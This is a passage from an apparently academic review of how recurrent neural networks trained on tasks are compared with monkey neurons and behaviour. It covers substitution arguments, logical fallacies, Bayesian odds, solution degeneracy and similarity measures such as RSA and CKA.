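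Substitution needs the strongest match because the neurons being replaced were never recorded, so nobody can check the result against them. By contrast, later recordings will eventually contradict a wrong hypothesis, and researchers can find a method's mistakes by comparing its results with the known wiring. It may also be hard to find one network that suits every job. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that a model's predictive accuracy trades off against the understanding it gives. If so, the best network for filling in missing data may be a poor one for explanation.

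### The substitution argument

Written out, the reasoning behind the third use goes like this:

1. The network and the monkey perform the same task for the same reward.
2. The network reproduces feature F of the recorded neurons.
3. Systems that are alike in task, reward and F share a mechanism.
4. Therefore, what researchers see in the rest of the network also holds of the neurons they did not record.

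Suppose that F is ramping in the random-dot task, and a researcher finds that the network's "left" and "right" units suppress each other. The argument then implies that unrecorded neurons in the monkey do so too.

Researchers can check the first two premises. The first is only roughly true, since a network that receives two noisy numbers and a reward of 1 isn't quite doing what a thirsty monkey does with a screen of dots. Researchers can test the second by measurement. The third is in dispute, and nobody can check it directly without knowing the monkey's mechanism, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

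Performing the same task is not enough for a network to stand in for neurons. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings arrived at qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks that learned to switch between rhythms, and recommends many training runs to separate the robust parts of a mechanism from those particular to one run. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues compared 3,400 recurrent networks on four neuroscience tasks and also found that networks with similar performance can differ markedly in their internal workings.

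So most of the support for premise 3 has to come from feature F, and sometimes it can. For example, the networks in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* fell into a handful of classes, and their activity on ordinary trials partly predicted which class each network belonged to. An experimenter could record that kind of activity in an animal.

Philosophers of science have proposed that a model explains a system only if its parts map onto the parts of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes how Cao and Yamins loosened this condition, so that a model can leave out detail and still count as explanatory. This seems reasonable for explanation, but substitution needs a mapping that covers whatever the researcher wants to infer. For example, two systems might both keep a running total of the evidence, the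 first by mutual suppression and the second without it. They would share a mechanism in the loose sense, but it would be wrong to infer from the first that the second uses suppression.

### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, attack this kind of reasoning with elementary logic. They mostly have human brain scans in mind, but they intend the objection for any argument of the same form. Let P be "the model correlates with behavioural or neural data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". They find researchers reasoning as follows:

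If P, then Q. P. Therefore Q.

This form of argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes its first sentence. Anyone who did would also have to infer "not P" from "not Q". An image classifier can mistake a subtly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, which people don't do. Researchers respond by trying to improve the classifier, not by concluding that it never correlated with human data.

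Researchers do believe the converse, that if a model works the way the brain does (Q), it should produce data like the brain's (P). But Q doesn't follow from P and "if Q, then P." Inferring Q anyway is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Premise 3 makes this mistake easy because it moves from a shared result to a shared cause.

Guest and Martin illustrate the danger with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from the outside, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who inferred from the matching displays that the insides also match would conclude that the digital clock needs winding. The substitution argument has the same form, with the display as feature F and the need for winding as the fact about the unrecorded part.

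Guest and Martin accept some reasoning by analogy. Following the philosopher John Norton, they hold that an analogy is only as good as the facts that support it. You can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from a single sample, but you can't do the same with wax, because "wax" covers various substances. Whether two systems that share F are more like two samples of an element or two lumps of wax is a factual question, and Guest and Martin stress that nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms well enough to assume the answer.

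### How far a match moves the odds

Defenders can reply that hardly any scientific inference is deductively valid. Evidence makes hypotheses more or less likely, and a match between a network and neurons is evidence. Guest and Martin partly agree, noting that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But they add that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and that adding probabilities to an argument doesn't help if its premises are false.

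Bayes' rule shows what a match is worth. Let M be the hypothesis that the monkey shares the network's mechanism, and R a rival hypothesis about how the monkey does the task. Then

P(M | F) / P(R | F) = [P(M) / P(R)] × [P(F | M) / P(F | R)]

The left side gives the odds of M against R after the researcher observes feature F in the monkey's neurons. The first factor on the right gives the odds before that observation. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable F is under each hypothesis.

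As a made-up example, suppose that M and R are the only candidates and are equally likely at first. If F has a probability of 0.9 under M and 0.8 under R, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and observing F raises the probability of M from 50 to about 53 per cent. If F instead has a probability of only 0.1 under R, the odds in favour of M increase ninefold and its probability rises to 90 per cent. The network reproduces the feature equally well in both cases, and only the probability of F under R differs. The result also depends on the starting probability. If M had started at 10 per cent, the same ninefold increase in the odds would have raised it only to 50 per cent.

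Weak matches add up slowly. Ten independent features with a ratio of 1.125 each would multiply the odds by about 3.2, much less than the single feature with a ratio of 9. The features in real studies are also rarely independent. Ramping, changes of mind and a confidence signal could all follow from one running total of evidence, in which case the second and third matches add little to the first.

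This ratio helps in judging the features that networks have reproduced. The *eLife* referee objected, in effect, that the ratio for mixed selectivity is close to 1. The correlation Márton and colleagues found between networks and prefrontal neurons is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason, since untrained networks reached most of it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from outside monkey research. Centaur is a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted people's behaviour and that its internal activity had become more aligned with human brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models information about the structure of a standard reinforcement-learning task, without training them on it. These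 models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference, and models without the special training also reached high alignment with brain scans. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a model shares a human mechanism because its output matches human output. The fit was nearly as likely without Centaur's special training as with it, so it was poor evidence that the training had produced something human-like.

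Cao and Yamins borrow a contrasting example from the philosopher Ronald Giere. Given what was known about X-rays, a double helix was very likely to produce the pattern of spots seen in the photographs of DNA, and a very different structure was unlikely to, so few people would call it a fallacy to infer the helix from that pattern.

The likelihood reply is weakest at R, because a researcher can't work out how probable a feature is under a rival that nobody has thought of. Training more networks may not reveal such a rival, which is why the 40 identical solutions are a problem. The networks in that experiment received two noisy signals and a cue, and had to report the running total of the cued signal. Every ordinary network stored the total as a position along a line of states at which its activity could rest.

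Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network on the same task, adding a penalty that increased with how well a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from the new network's. They exempted the activity that drives the output, which has to be similar in any network that gets the right answers. The new network solved the task with oscillations instead of resting points. Repeating the procedure produced another alternative. Under the training conditions, these networks were usually less accurate than those trained without the penalty, although the second alternative did better when the signals were very noisy.

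A match between a network and neural recordings can be informative when there is a rival network to compare. In the ordinary networks, one fixed linear formula recovers the strength of both signals throughout the trial, but in the oscillating network, the same kind of formula often gives the wrong value for the signal the network is supposed to ignore. Recordings from animals on similar tasks resemble the ordinary networks in this respect, which is evidence against the oscillating network. Ordinary networks match recordings less well on simple memory tasks, because they hold a memory in steady activity, while recorded activity can change a great deal as an animal remembers. Qian and Pehlevan also cite work by Pagan and colleagues, in which a large population of networks trained on one decision task covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with the neural data. Agreement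 among trained networks can therefore make rival solutions seem rarer than they are.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins give the best argument that premise 3 is sometimes true. They say that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and so the more alike any two of those systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. By their definition, task A is harder than task B if everything that solves A can also solve B. Many kinds of network could tell apart two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories.

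A hard task should strengthen the substitution argument in two ways. It raises the starting odds of a shared mechanism, because a network and a brain that both succeed at the task have fewer ways to differ. It also tends to lower P(F | R), because neural responses to varied natural images are so complicated that a network that worked differently would be unlikely to predict them by luck.

Cao and Yamins rely on evidence from vision. Networks trained only to categorise photographs predict the responses of neurons in several areas of the monkey's visual cortex, with later layers of the network corresponding to later areas. This match is worth taking seriously because rival predictors did less well. The rivals were untrained networks, layers that correspond to the wrong area, and even real neurons from other parts of the brain.

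Cao and Yamins themselves call the principle a tautology, and it is one for the number of solutions, since adding a requirement can never add solutions. That the remaining solutions will also be more similar is a further claim, which *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) challenges. On this view, what matters is how much the solutions differ. Two solutions that worked in completely different ways would make a network less reliable as a stand-in, while a thousand variations on one mechanism would not. The paper proposes removing parameters from a model to see whether the behaviours that disappear are those with the most varied solutions or the least varied.

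The definition of "harder" also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. For example, a network that sorts photographs can't do the random-dot task, so by this definition neither task is harder.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, close some of the gap between "fewer" and "more similar" with mathematical proofs. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it. (A unit's nonlinearity is the bend in its response, such as the cut-off at zero in Song and colleagues' networks.) Suppose that two networks solve the task, and that at two neighbouring layers a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that many individual units must then match too, up to a change of scale. The share that match is at least

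m / d

where d is the number of units in the first network's layer. If a task forces a layer of 100 units to use 80 of them, at least 80 per cent have a counterpart in the other network. If an easy task needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5 per cent.

They also prove that if neither network has redundant units, agreement at the last layer guarantees agreement at the earlier layers, except for weight settings that would have probability zero in a random draw. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably converge whenever both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task.

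That is close to a proof of premise 3, but it has conditions. Nobody has shown that brains are minimal in the required sense, although Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimality because it saves energy. Learning might also steer networks towards the exceptional weights, which they consider unlikely but leave open. They state their main theorems for networks in which activity passes through a series of layers, but they expect the ideas to carry over to recurrent networks.

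### Simple tasks, many solutions

Most laboratory tasks for monkeys are deliberately simple. The random-dot task, for instance, has only two possible answers. Cao and Yamins warn against such simplicity, arguing that the most reduced version of a task may have many dissimilar solutions, and that its data are then too easy to fit to distinguish between models. Their principle is the strongest support for premise 3, but it supports the premise least in simple tasks, the kind researchers have mostly used to compare recurrent actor-critic networks with monkeys.

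Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how much freedom a simple task can leave. Their network receives a single number, waits for a time τ and has to report the number. For a network of linear units, solving the task amounts to one equation:

cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

Here b holds the input weights, W the recurrent weights and c the output weights. I is the identity matrix, and the exponential describes how activity evolves during the delay. A network of 100 units has 10,200 weights that can be adjusted to satisfy this one equation.

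A network can hold the number in a single steady pattern of activity, which is the solution that standard training from small initial weights produces. It can also pass the number along a chain of patterns, where the signal starts faint and grows until it reaches the output at the right moment. The steady solution keeps the weights small but uses a lot of activity, while the chain uses less activity but needs larger weights. This complicates the speculation about evolution and energy, because a brain that economised on connections would end up with a different mechanism from one that economised on activity. When Qian and Pehlevan compared their networks with findings from a motor area of the cortex, the best match came from networks that were robust to noise and moderately economical with activity, a combination that standard training would not have produced.

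If easy tasks have many solutions, then the 40 networks trained on an easy task probably all agreed because the training method narrowed the choice. Agreement between networks can come from the task or from the way researchers train them, and only agreement that comes from the task gives any reason to expect the brain to match.

Recurrent networks show some of the effect that Cao and Yamins predict. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Huang and colleagues found that on harder tasks, networks trained from different starting points became more similar in their dynamics, meaning the way their activity evolves over time, but more different in their weights. A researcher can therefore infer the overall course of activity in unrecorded neurons with more confidence than the connections between them.

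Cao and Yamins suggest that one way to keep a simple task is to shrink the network until it is only just big enough, so that it has fewer ways to solve the task. They point to the fruit fly, which tracks its direction with a small circuit that seems close to optimal. In a comparison with monkeys, this constrains only the network, because the monkey's cortex stays the same size.

Evolution and years of experience have also shaped the monkey's brain for much harder problems, and it may well reuse those circuits for the dots. A network that starts from random weights and is trained on only one task has no such history. Training it on many tasks might help, and Qian and Pehlevan propose checking whether this makes alternative solutions harder to find. Yamins and Nayebi would also change the animal experiments, using more complex tasks and natural stimuli that need little training. Cao and Yamins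 admit that such experiments are harder to control.

None of this helps with recordings already collected in simple tasks. Such tasks rule out few mechanisms, so researchers have to use the recorded features to rule out the rest. They can deliberately build networks that solve the same task with different mechanisms, using a penalty like Qian and Pehlevan's, and look for a measurement that differs between the networks.

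## How far matching behaviour goes

A network matches a monkey's behaviour when the two agree in choices, errors and response times. This is the easiest resemblance to check because it requires no electrodes. The more closely researchers compare the two behaviours, the more rival mechanisms they can rule out.

### Five grades of match

A full description of behaviour would be the probability

P(a, t | s, h)

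that a subject gives response a at time t, where s is the exact stimulus, down to the last dot, and h is everything that happened on earlier trials. The coarser measures are averages of this one. Averaging over all stimuli of the same strength, and over all histories, leaves the choices and response times at each level of difficulty. Ignoring the times leaves the choice curve, which plots choices against the strength of the stimulus. Averaging over all strengths leaves accuracy. Two subjects with the same full description must agree on every average, but two subjects with the same average can still differ in the details. A finer comparison can therefore exclude mechanisms that a coarser one lets through.

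Two subjects can have the same accuracy but different choice curves. If half the trials are easy and half are hard, a subject that gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones right has an accuracy of 80 per cent, and so does a subject that gets 80 per cent of each right. Matching response times as well excludes more mechanisms, because a candidate mechanism must also be slow on the trials where the monkey is slow.

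Behaviour that matches at these three grades can still come from very different mechanisms, as Wispinski and colleagues' agents with and without recurrence show. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (2020) treats this as a general problem. It compares three strategies, one that adds up noisy samples until the total reaches a bound and two that never add them up, and works out what an experimenter would observe under each.

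Choices on individual trials can separate such strategies. If a trial has seven pulses of motion, six of strength 2 to the right and one of strength 7 to the left, a subject that adds them up gets 5 to the right and answers "right", while one that goes by the strongest pulse answers "left". *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques* (2018) reports an experiment with seven pulses per trial. On most trials where the strongest pulse pointed against the net direction, both humans and macaques chose the net direction.

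Another test measures how much each moment of the stimulus affects the choice. Extrema detection always gives more weight to early moments, because the first sample that is strong enough determines the choice. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (2023) found that the weights increased over time in humans and did not fall steadily in monkeys, so extrema detection can't explain either pattern.

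The last grade is a match in characteristic errors, where the two subjects fail in the same way as well as on the same trials. Any competent system gives the right answer, so rival mechanisms often differ most in their mistakes. When a task allows many responses, the wrong answer itself can show what the subject confused with what, but when it allows only two, researchers have to sort the errors by the circumstances that produced them. Either way, they need a lot of data, because errors are rare and have to be divided into kinds.

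### The same task at different stages of learning

Sorting errors in this way revealed a difference between monkeys and humans that their accuracy didn't show. Wittig and colleagues gave both species a memory task called Match-First, in which the subject sees a series of images, or cues, and answers "yes" if the last matches the first. Both species did well at most versions of this and two similar tasks, but they made different mistakes in the four-cue version.

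If A is the last cue and X is any other cue, the right answer is "yes" to A-X-X-A and "no" to X-A-X-A and X-X-A-A. Monkeys wrongly answered "yes" more often to X-A-X-A than to X-X-A-A, while humans made the two mistakes about equally often. Wittig and colleagues suggested that the monkeys used a "recency" strategy, in which a "yes" becomes more likely the closer the earlier A was to the first position. Humans seemed to compare only the first and last cues.

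Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, asked where the difference might come from. They trained LSTM networks on these tasks with an actor-critic method, giving a reward of 5 for a correct answer and −5 for a wrong one. They tested networks of 5 to 500 units at intervals over 50,000 training trials.

In the four-cue version with five possible cues, networks of every size first answered at random, then made the same kind of mistake as the monkeys, and finally showed the human pattern. After 20,000 trials, networks with 25 units got 77.6 per cent right, close to the monkeys' score. Monkeys and humans may therefore be at different points on the same learning curve. Other versions of the task showed the middle stage less clearly, partly because the team sampled too few trials or tested the networks too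 rarely during training.

The networks at the middle stage were not using recency, even though their errors suggested it. Under a recency strategy, the identity of the first cue should make no difference, so with five cues, each of the four possible first cues should account for 25 per cent of the X-A-X-A errors. In the networks, these shares ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. When A was cue 1, for example, sequences that began with cue 2 produced 68 per cent of the errors, and those that began with cue 5 produced only 0.3 per cent.

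The apparent recency came from how the networks stored the sequences. Each cue was entered as a number from 1 to 5, and sequences that began with neighbouring numbers occupied neighbouring regions of the network's activity. Halfway through training these regions still overlapped, so the network sometimes mistook 2-1-X-1 for 1-X-X-1. The second cue also shifted the activity in a similar direction to the first, with an average angle of 38.5 degrees between them. A sequence beginning 2-1 was therefore closer to the region for sequences beginning with 1 than a sequence beginning 2-3 was. By 50,000 trials the regions were further apart and the angle had grown to 61.5 degrees.

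This account predicts that the effect appears only when A is cue 1 or cue 5, at the ends of the range, and Tsuda and colleagues found this pattern.

They then gave each cue its own input line, so that no two cues were more alike than any others. The networks still made more X-A-X-A errors. Averaged over ten networks, the errors were now spread evenly over the first cues, as expected from a recency strategy. But each network's errors were very uneven, and different networks confused different cues. The average therefore supported a recency strategy that none of the networks was using. Pooling the errors of several monkeys could mislead researchers in the same way.

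Tsuda and colleagues propose a test that nobody has yet done, which is to sort the monkeys' errors by first cue. An even spread would suggest that the monkeys really use recency, while an uneven spread would suggest that they are more like the half-trained networks.

The experiment also complicates the first premise of the substitution argument, that the network and the monkey perform the same task for the same reward. The task, reward and architecture stayed the same, but the pattern of errors still changed with practice. A description of the task therefore has to include how the subject learned it and for how long. Monkeys spend months in training that starts with sitting still, while people hear the rules and finish within a day. Researchers usually train a network until it does the task well, but if the monkey is still at the 78 per cent stage, they may do better to stop training the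 network there too.

The idea that monkeys and humans share a learning curve is still only a hypothesis. The networks show that practice alone could produce both patterns. But because the networks had no language, they can't show how much of the human pattern comes from being told the rules.

### Equal accuracy, different representations

Networks with different training histories can still differ after they reach the same accuracy. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

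Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates. Mutlu measured the difference between their representations by subtracting a standard similarity score for two of the layers from 1, so 0 means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.127 to 0.153. More shared training did not remove the difference. In a longer run with five pairs, it averaged 0.190 after 50,000 updates, although accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points.

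Both networks in a pair still held the information they needed. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on the activity of one layer of each. With 500 examples of each digit, the classifiers for the two networks differed in accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

The networks' behaviour matched only at the coarsest grade, however. Matched pairs gave different answers to about 3.1 per cent of the images. Across all 20 pairs after 10,000 updates, the figure was 2.7 per cent. Two networks can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so with error rates of 1.4 and 1.5 per cent they could have disagreed on at most 2.9 per cent of the images. Their disagreement was close to that maximum, so they must have made mostly different mistakes. Comparing their answers image by image would have revealed a difference without anyone looking inside the networks.

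Mutlu's result shows that equally accurate networks can have different representations. But these networks learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement and have no recurrence, so the result does not show how often this happens in actor-critic networks.

### Identical outputs from different circuits

Even a perfect match in outputs sometimes provides no evidence about the mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small systems to prove this in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. One is a recurrent network of four units, each either on or off. At every update, each unit should switch on if an odd number of the other three are on (the parity rule). The four units follow this rule 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The other system is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7 per cent of the time. In both, the input is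 the starting state of unit 1. The output, two updates later, is the state of unit 1 in the recurrent network and of unit 3 in the chain.

The outputs match because most of the recurrent network's starting state cancels out. Write S = −1 for a unit that is on and S = +1 for one that is off, so that parity becomes multiplication. Leaving out the noise, the output after two updates is

(S₁S₃S₄) × (S₁S₂S₄) × (S₁S₂S₃) = S₁³ S₂² S₃² S₄² = S₁

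The three brackets are the states of units 2, 3 and 4 after the first update. Every square equals 1, so only the input is left. Noise multiplies each unit's state by a random sign, which averages 2p − 1 for a unit with reliability p. The combined average is 0.155 for both the whole recurrent network (0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) and the two links of the chain (0.394 × 0.394). So in both systems the output equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the other units' starting states.

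Under Bayes' rule, trials that show only the input and the output leave the odds between the two systems unchanged, however many are run. Recording an interior unit does change the odds. In the chain, unit 2 copies the input at the first update, while in the recurrent network its state depends on units 1, 3 and 4 together. If the recurrent network is the true system, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that inverts its readings on one trial in ten. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. These numbers assume that the experimenter knows both candidates exactly and only has to choose between them, which is never the case with a monkey.

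This match holds only at a delay of two updates. The outputs differ after one update or three, so a richer behavioural test would distinguish the two systems. But He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network of this general kind has a feed-forward twin with the same input-output behaviour at any chosen delay. The twin has a separate copy of all the units for every time step, so a network of 4 units followed for 10 steps needs a twin with 44 units.

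Ordinary training can also produce networks with the same behaviour but different circuits. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. To find the smallest group of units that carried the answer, the team copied a group's activity from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output now matched the first sequence's answer. The smallest group that passed this test more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

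Recording a network's internal activity helps only if the recording captures the relevant difference. In another simulation, He and colleagues compared two versions of the parity network that differed only in the reliability of unit 4, 85 per cent in one and 55 per cent in the other. They simulated 256 pairs of datasets for each of three ways of recording and tried to tell which version had more integrated information, a measure of how much a system loses when it is cut into parts.

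| Recording | Pairs resolved, smaller budget | Pairs resolved, four times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Units 1–3, after one update | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| All four units, after one update | 256 of 256 | 256 of 256 |
| Units 1–3, after two updates | 0 of 256 | 256 of 256 |

After one update, the reliability of unit 4 has affected only unit 4, so no number of recordings from the other three units can reveal it. After a second update, unit 4's errors have spread to the other units, and enough recordings from those three can reveal the difference. Recordings of real brains also miss some neurons, which is a basic reason it is difficult to fit models to them.

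### Training networks to make the monkey's mistakes

Most task-trained networks are unlikely to match an animal's characteristic errors, because their training discourages all errors. In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained recurrent networks to make such errors. These networks resembled recorded neurons in ways that networks trained for accuracy did not, which is some of the best evidence that rich behaviour can reveal something about mechanism.

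In the task, the subject sees two coloured items, waits, gets a cue that picks out one of them, waits again and reports its colour as a point on a colour circle. People and monkeys sometimes report the colour of the wrong item, which is called a swap error. Two monkeys recorded by Panichello and Buschman made swap errors on roughly 10 per cent of trials. Networks trained for accuracy did not make swap errors, even when Radmard and colleagues added noise or moved the items closer together than they had been in training.

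Radmard and colleagues therefore generated artificial responses from a statistical model of swap errors and trained networks to reproduce the whole distribution, which has one peak at the right colour and another at the wrong item's colour. They adapted the method from diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Their network turns noise into a colour report during the second wait.

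Researchers compared these networks with neurons in the monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex. In the space of neural activity, the possible colours of each item form a ring. Before the cue, the rings for the upper and lower items lie in perpendicular planes. During the cue, the planes turn until they are parallel, and they stay parallel until the monkey responds.

Networks trained to make swap errors on 5 to 10 per cent of trials showed the same sharp and lasting alignment, though the team had not fitted them to any neural data. Networks trained for accuracy did not fully reproduce it. Neither did networks trained with the diffusion method on responses without swaps, so the diffusion method alone was not enough.

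The alignment depended on the pattern of errors as well as their frequency. In another version of the task, the cue was a location that could vary from trial to trial. People swap more often when the two items are close together. Networks trained with this dependence on distance developed the alignment, while those that swapped at a constant rate of 5 per cent did not. But the monkeys' items were always in the same two places, so their recordings can't confirm the role of distance.

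There are other reasons for caution. Radmard and colleagues tuned the statistical model by hand instead of fitting it to the monkeys' individual responses. The features that their networks "predicted" were already in the literature. Nobody has yet tested one new prediction, that swap errors should be more frequent on trials where the two planes are more closely aligned before the cue. The team also chose the architecture partly to make the behaviour possible. Simpler networks struggled to produce responses with two peaks, so the team gave each unit a branching tree of inputs, like the dendrites of a real neuron. Most importantly, the comparison rules out networks that don't make the monkeys' errors, but it doesn't include a rival that makes the same errors by another mechanism.

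### How much rich behaviour can support

Behaviour is better for ruling out mechanisms than for confirming them. If a network and a monkey reliably make different mistakes under the same conditions, the processes behind those mistakes must differ in some way, and we can conclude this without neural recordings. Matching mistakes make the network a better source of hypotheses, and the results of Radmard and colleagues give some reason to expect that its internal activity will be more like the monkey's.

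A behavioural match is not enough to justify using a network in place of unrecorded neurons. The parity network and the chain behave identically at the chosen delay, yet inferring the internal workings of one from the other would give the wrong answer. A detailed match can shorten the list of candidates, so that an experimenter knows which internal measurement would distinguish those that remain. This requires comparing individual networks with individual animals at similar stages of learning, because averages can hide important differences.

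## Measuring whether internal representations match

A network and a monkey can behave alike and still work differently, so researchers also compare their internal activity. The two have a representational match if their activity carries the same information and arranges it in the same way across conditions. The meaning of "the same way" depends on the measure, and common measures can disagree about the same pair of systems. Any score is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second monkey's activity would match the first's.

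### Three measures and a small example

Each measure compares two tables. Table X holds the activity of the network's units, with a row for each condition and a column for each unit. Table Y does the same for the recorded neurons. Both tables need the same conditions, but the number of columns can differ. Researchers usually subtract each column's average from its values first, so some values are negative.

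As a made-up example, suppose the dots move left or right and are red or green, which gives four conditions. The network has two units. The motion unit's activity is 1 for left and −1 for right, and the colour unit's activity is 1 for red and −1 for green.

The network has one motion unit and one colour unit. Three imaginary monkeys see the same dots. In monkey A, one neuron's activity is the sum of the two units' activity, and another's is the difference between them. Monkey B has a motion neuron and a colour neuron like the network's units, but its motion neuron responds three times as strongly as the network's motion unit. In monkey C, the electrode recorded only a motion neuron.

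Linear regression predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of the network's units:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The fit chooses the weights w that make the squared error smallest, often with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The score can be the correlation between predicted and actual activity, or the share of the variance that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

The network predicts all the neurons in the example perfectly. For monkey A's first neuron, both weights are 1, and for monkey B's motion neuron, they are 3 and 0. Regression can also run the other way, from neurons to units. The neurons of monkeys A and B predict both units perfectly, but monkey C's neuron explains all of the variance in the motion unit and none in the colour unit, for an average R² of 0.5.

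Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between conditions. For every pair of conditions, it measures how far apart the two patterns of activity are. These distances form a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and the score is the correlation between the two matrices:

RSA(X, Y) = Corr(RDM(X), RDM(Y))

In the network, two conditions are 2 apart if they differ only in motion or only in colour, and 2.83 (√8) apart if they differ in both. In monkey A, these distances are 2.83 and 4. Both are larger by the same factor, so the correlation with the network is 1. In monkey B, conditions that differ only in colour are 2 apart, but those that differ only in motion are 6 apart and those that differ in both are 6.32 apart, so the correlation falls to 0.56.

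Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing artificial networks. Its simplest version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. To get the top line, multiply each unit's activity by each neuron's, add up the products over the conditions, square each total and add the squares. The bottom line rescales the result so that a table compared with itself scores 1. For monkey B, the totals are 12 for the two motion signals, 4 for the two colour signals and 0 for the mixed pairs, so the top line is 144 + 16 = 160. The bottom line is 5.66 × 36.2, and CKA is 0.78. As Kornblith and colleagues show, the top line also measures how well the two systems agree about which conditions are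 similar, which makes CKA a close relative of RSA.

| | Regression, network to monkey (R²) | Regression, monkey to network (R²) | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey A (mixed signals) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monkey B (stronger motion signal) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Monkey C (motion only) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

### What the measures ignore

Monkey A gets a perfect score on all three measures, although neither of its neurons plays the same role as either of the network's units. Its activity is the network's activity rotated by 45 degrees and enlarged. Rotation and uniform scaling do not affect these measures, so they cannot show whether single units and single neurons play the same roles. A measure that paired each neuron with its most similar unit would find correlations of only 0.71.

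Regression also ignores how strong the signals are relative to one another, which is why it gives monkey B a perfect score. This can be justified, because whatever reads the signals can adjust its own weights to keep its output the same. But Kornblith and colleagues argue that relative strength matters. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar dominant signals, and a measure that ignores strength would count a match in the faintest signals as much as a match in the dominant ones. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a standard step in many networks, changes the relative strength of signals and affects how a network behaves.

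Too much flexibility can also make a score meaningless. Canonical correlation analysis, which Márton and colleagues used, allows any reversible reweighting of both the units and the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this freedom gives the same score to every representation with as many independent units as there are conditions. A thousand random units could therefore appear to match a recording with a thousand conditions. Regression has a similar weakness, so researchers test its predictions on conditions left out of the fit.

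RSA and CKA avoid this problem because they fit no weights, but they do pick up differences in architecture between recurrent networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a variant of canonical correlation. A network's similarity score with monkey neurons may therefore depend partly on whether it uses LSTM units or simpler ones.

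### Noise ceilings and inter-animal consistency

A neuron responds differently each time the monkey sees the same stimulus, so even a perfect model can't predict a recording perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could reach. To estimate it, researchers split the trials into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. If the halves correlate at 0.64, a perfect model should correlate with either half at about √0.64 = 0.8. A model that scores 0.6 would have a corrected score of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

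Inter-animal consistency is a different standard. It measures how well one animal's neurons predict another's under the same measure. Now the predictor is noisy too, and Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, correct for both sources of noise:

consistency(A → B) = Corr(M(A₁), B₂) / √[Corr(M(A₁), M(A₂)) × Corr(B₁, B₂)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the two halves of the trials, and M(A₁) is the prediction of monkey B's activity from monkey A's activity in the first half. The derivation is heuristic and assumes high correlations and well-behaved noise, so the correction is least reliable for weakly responding neurons.

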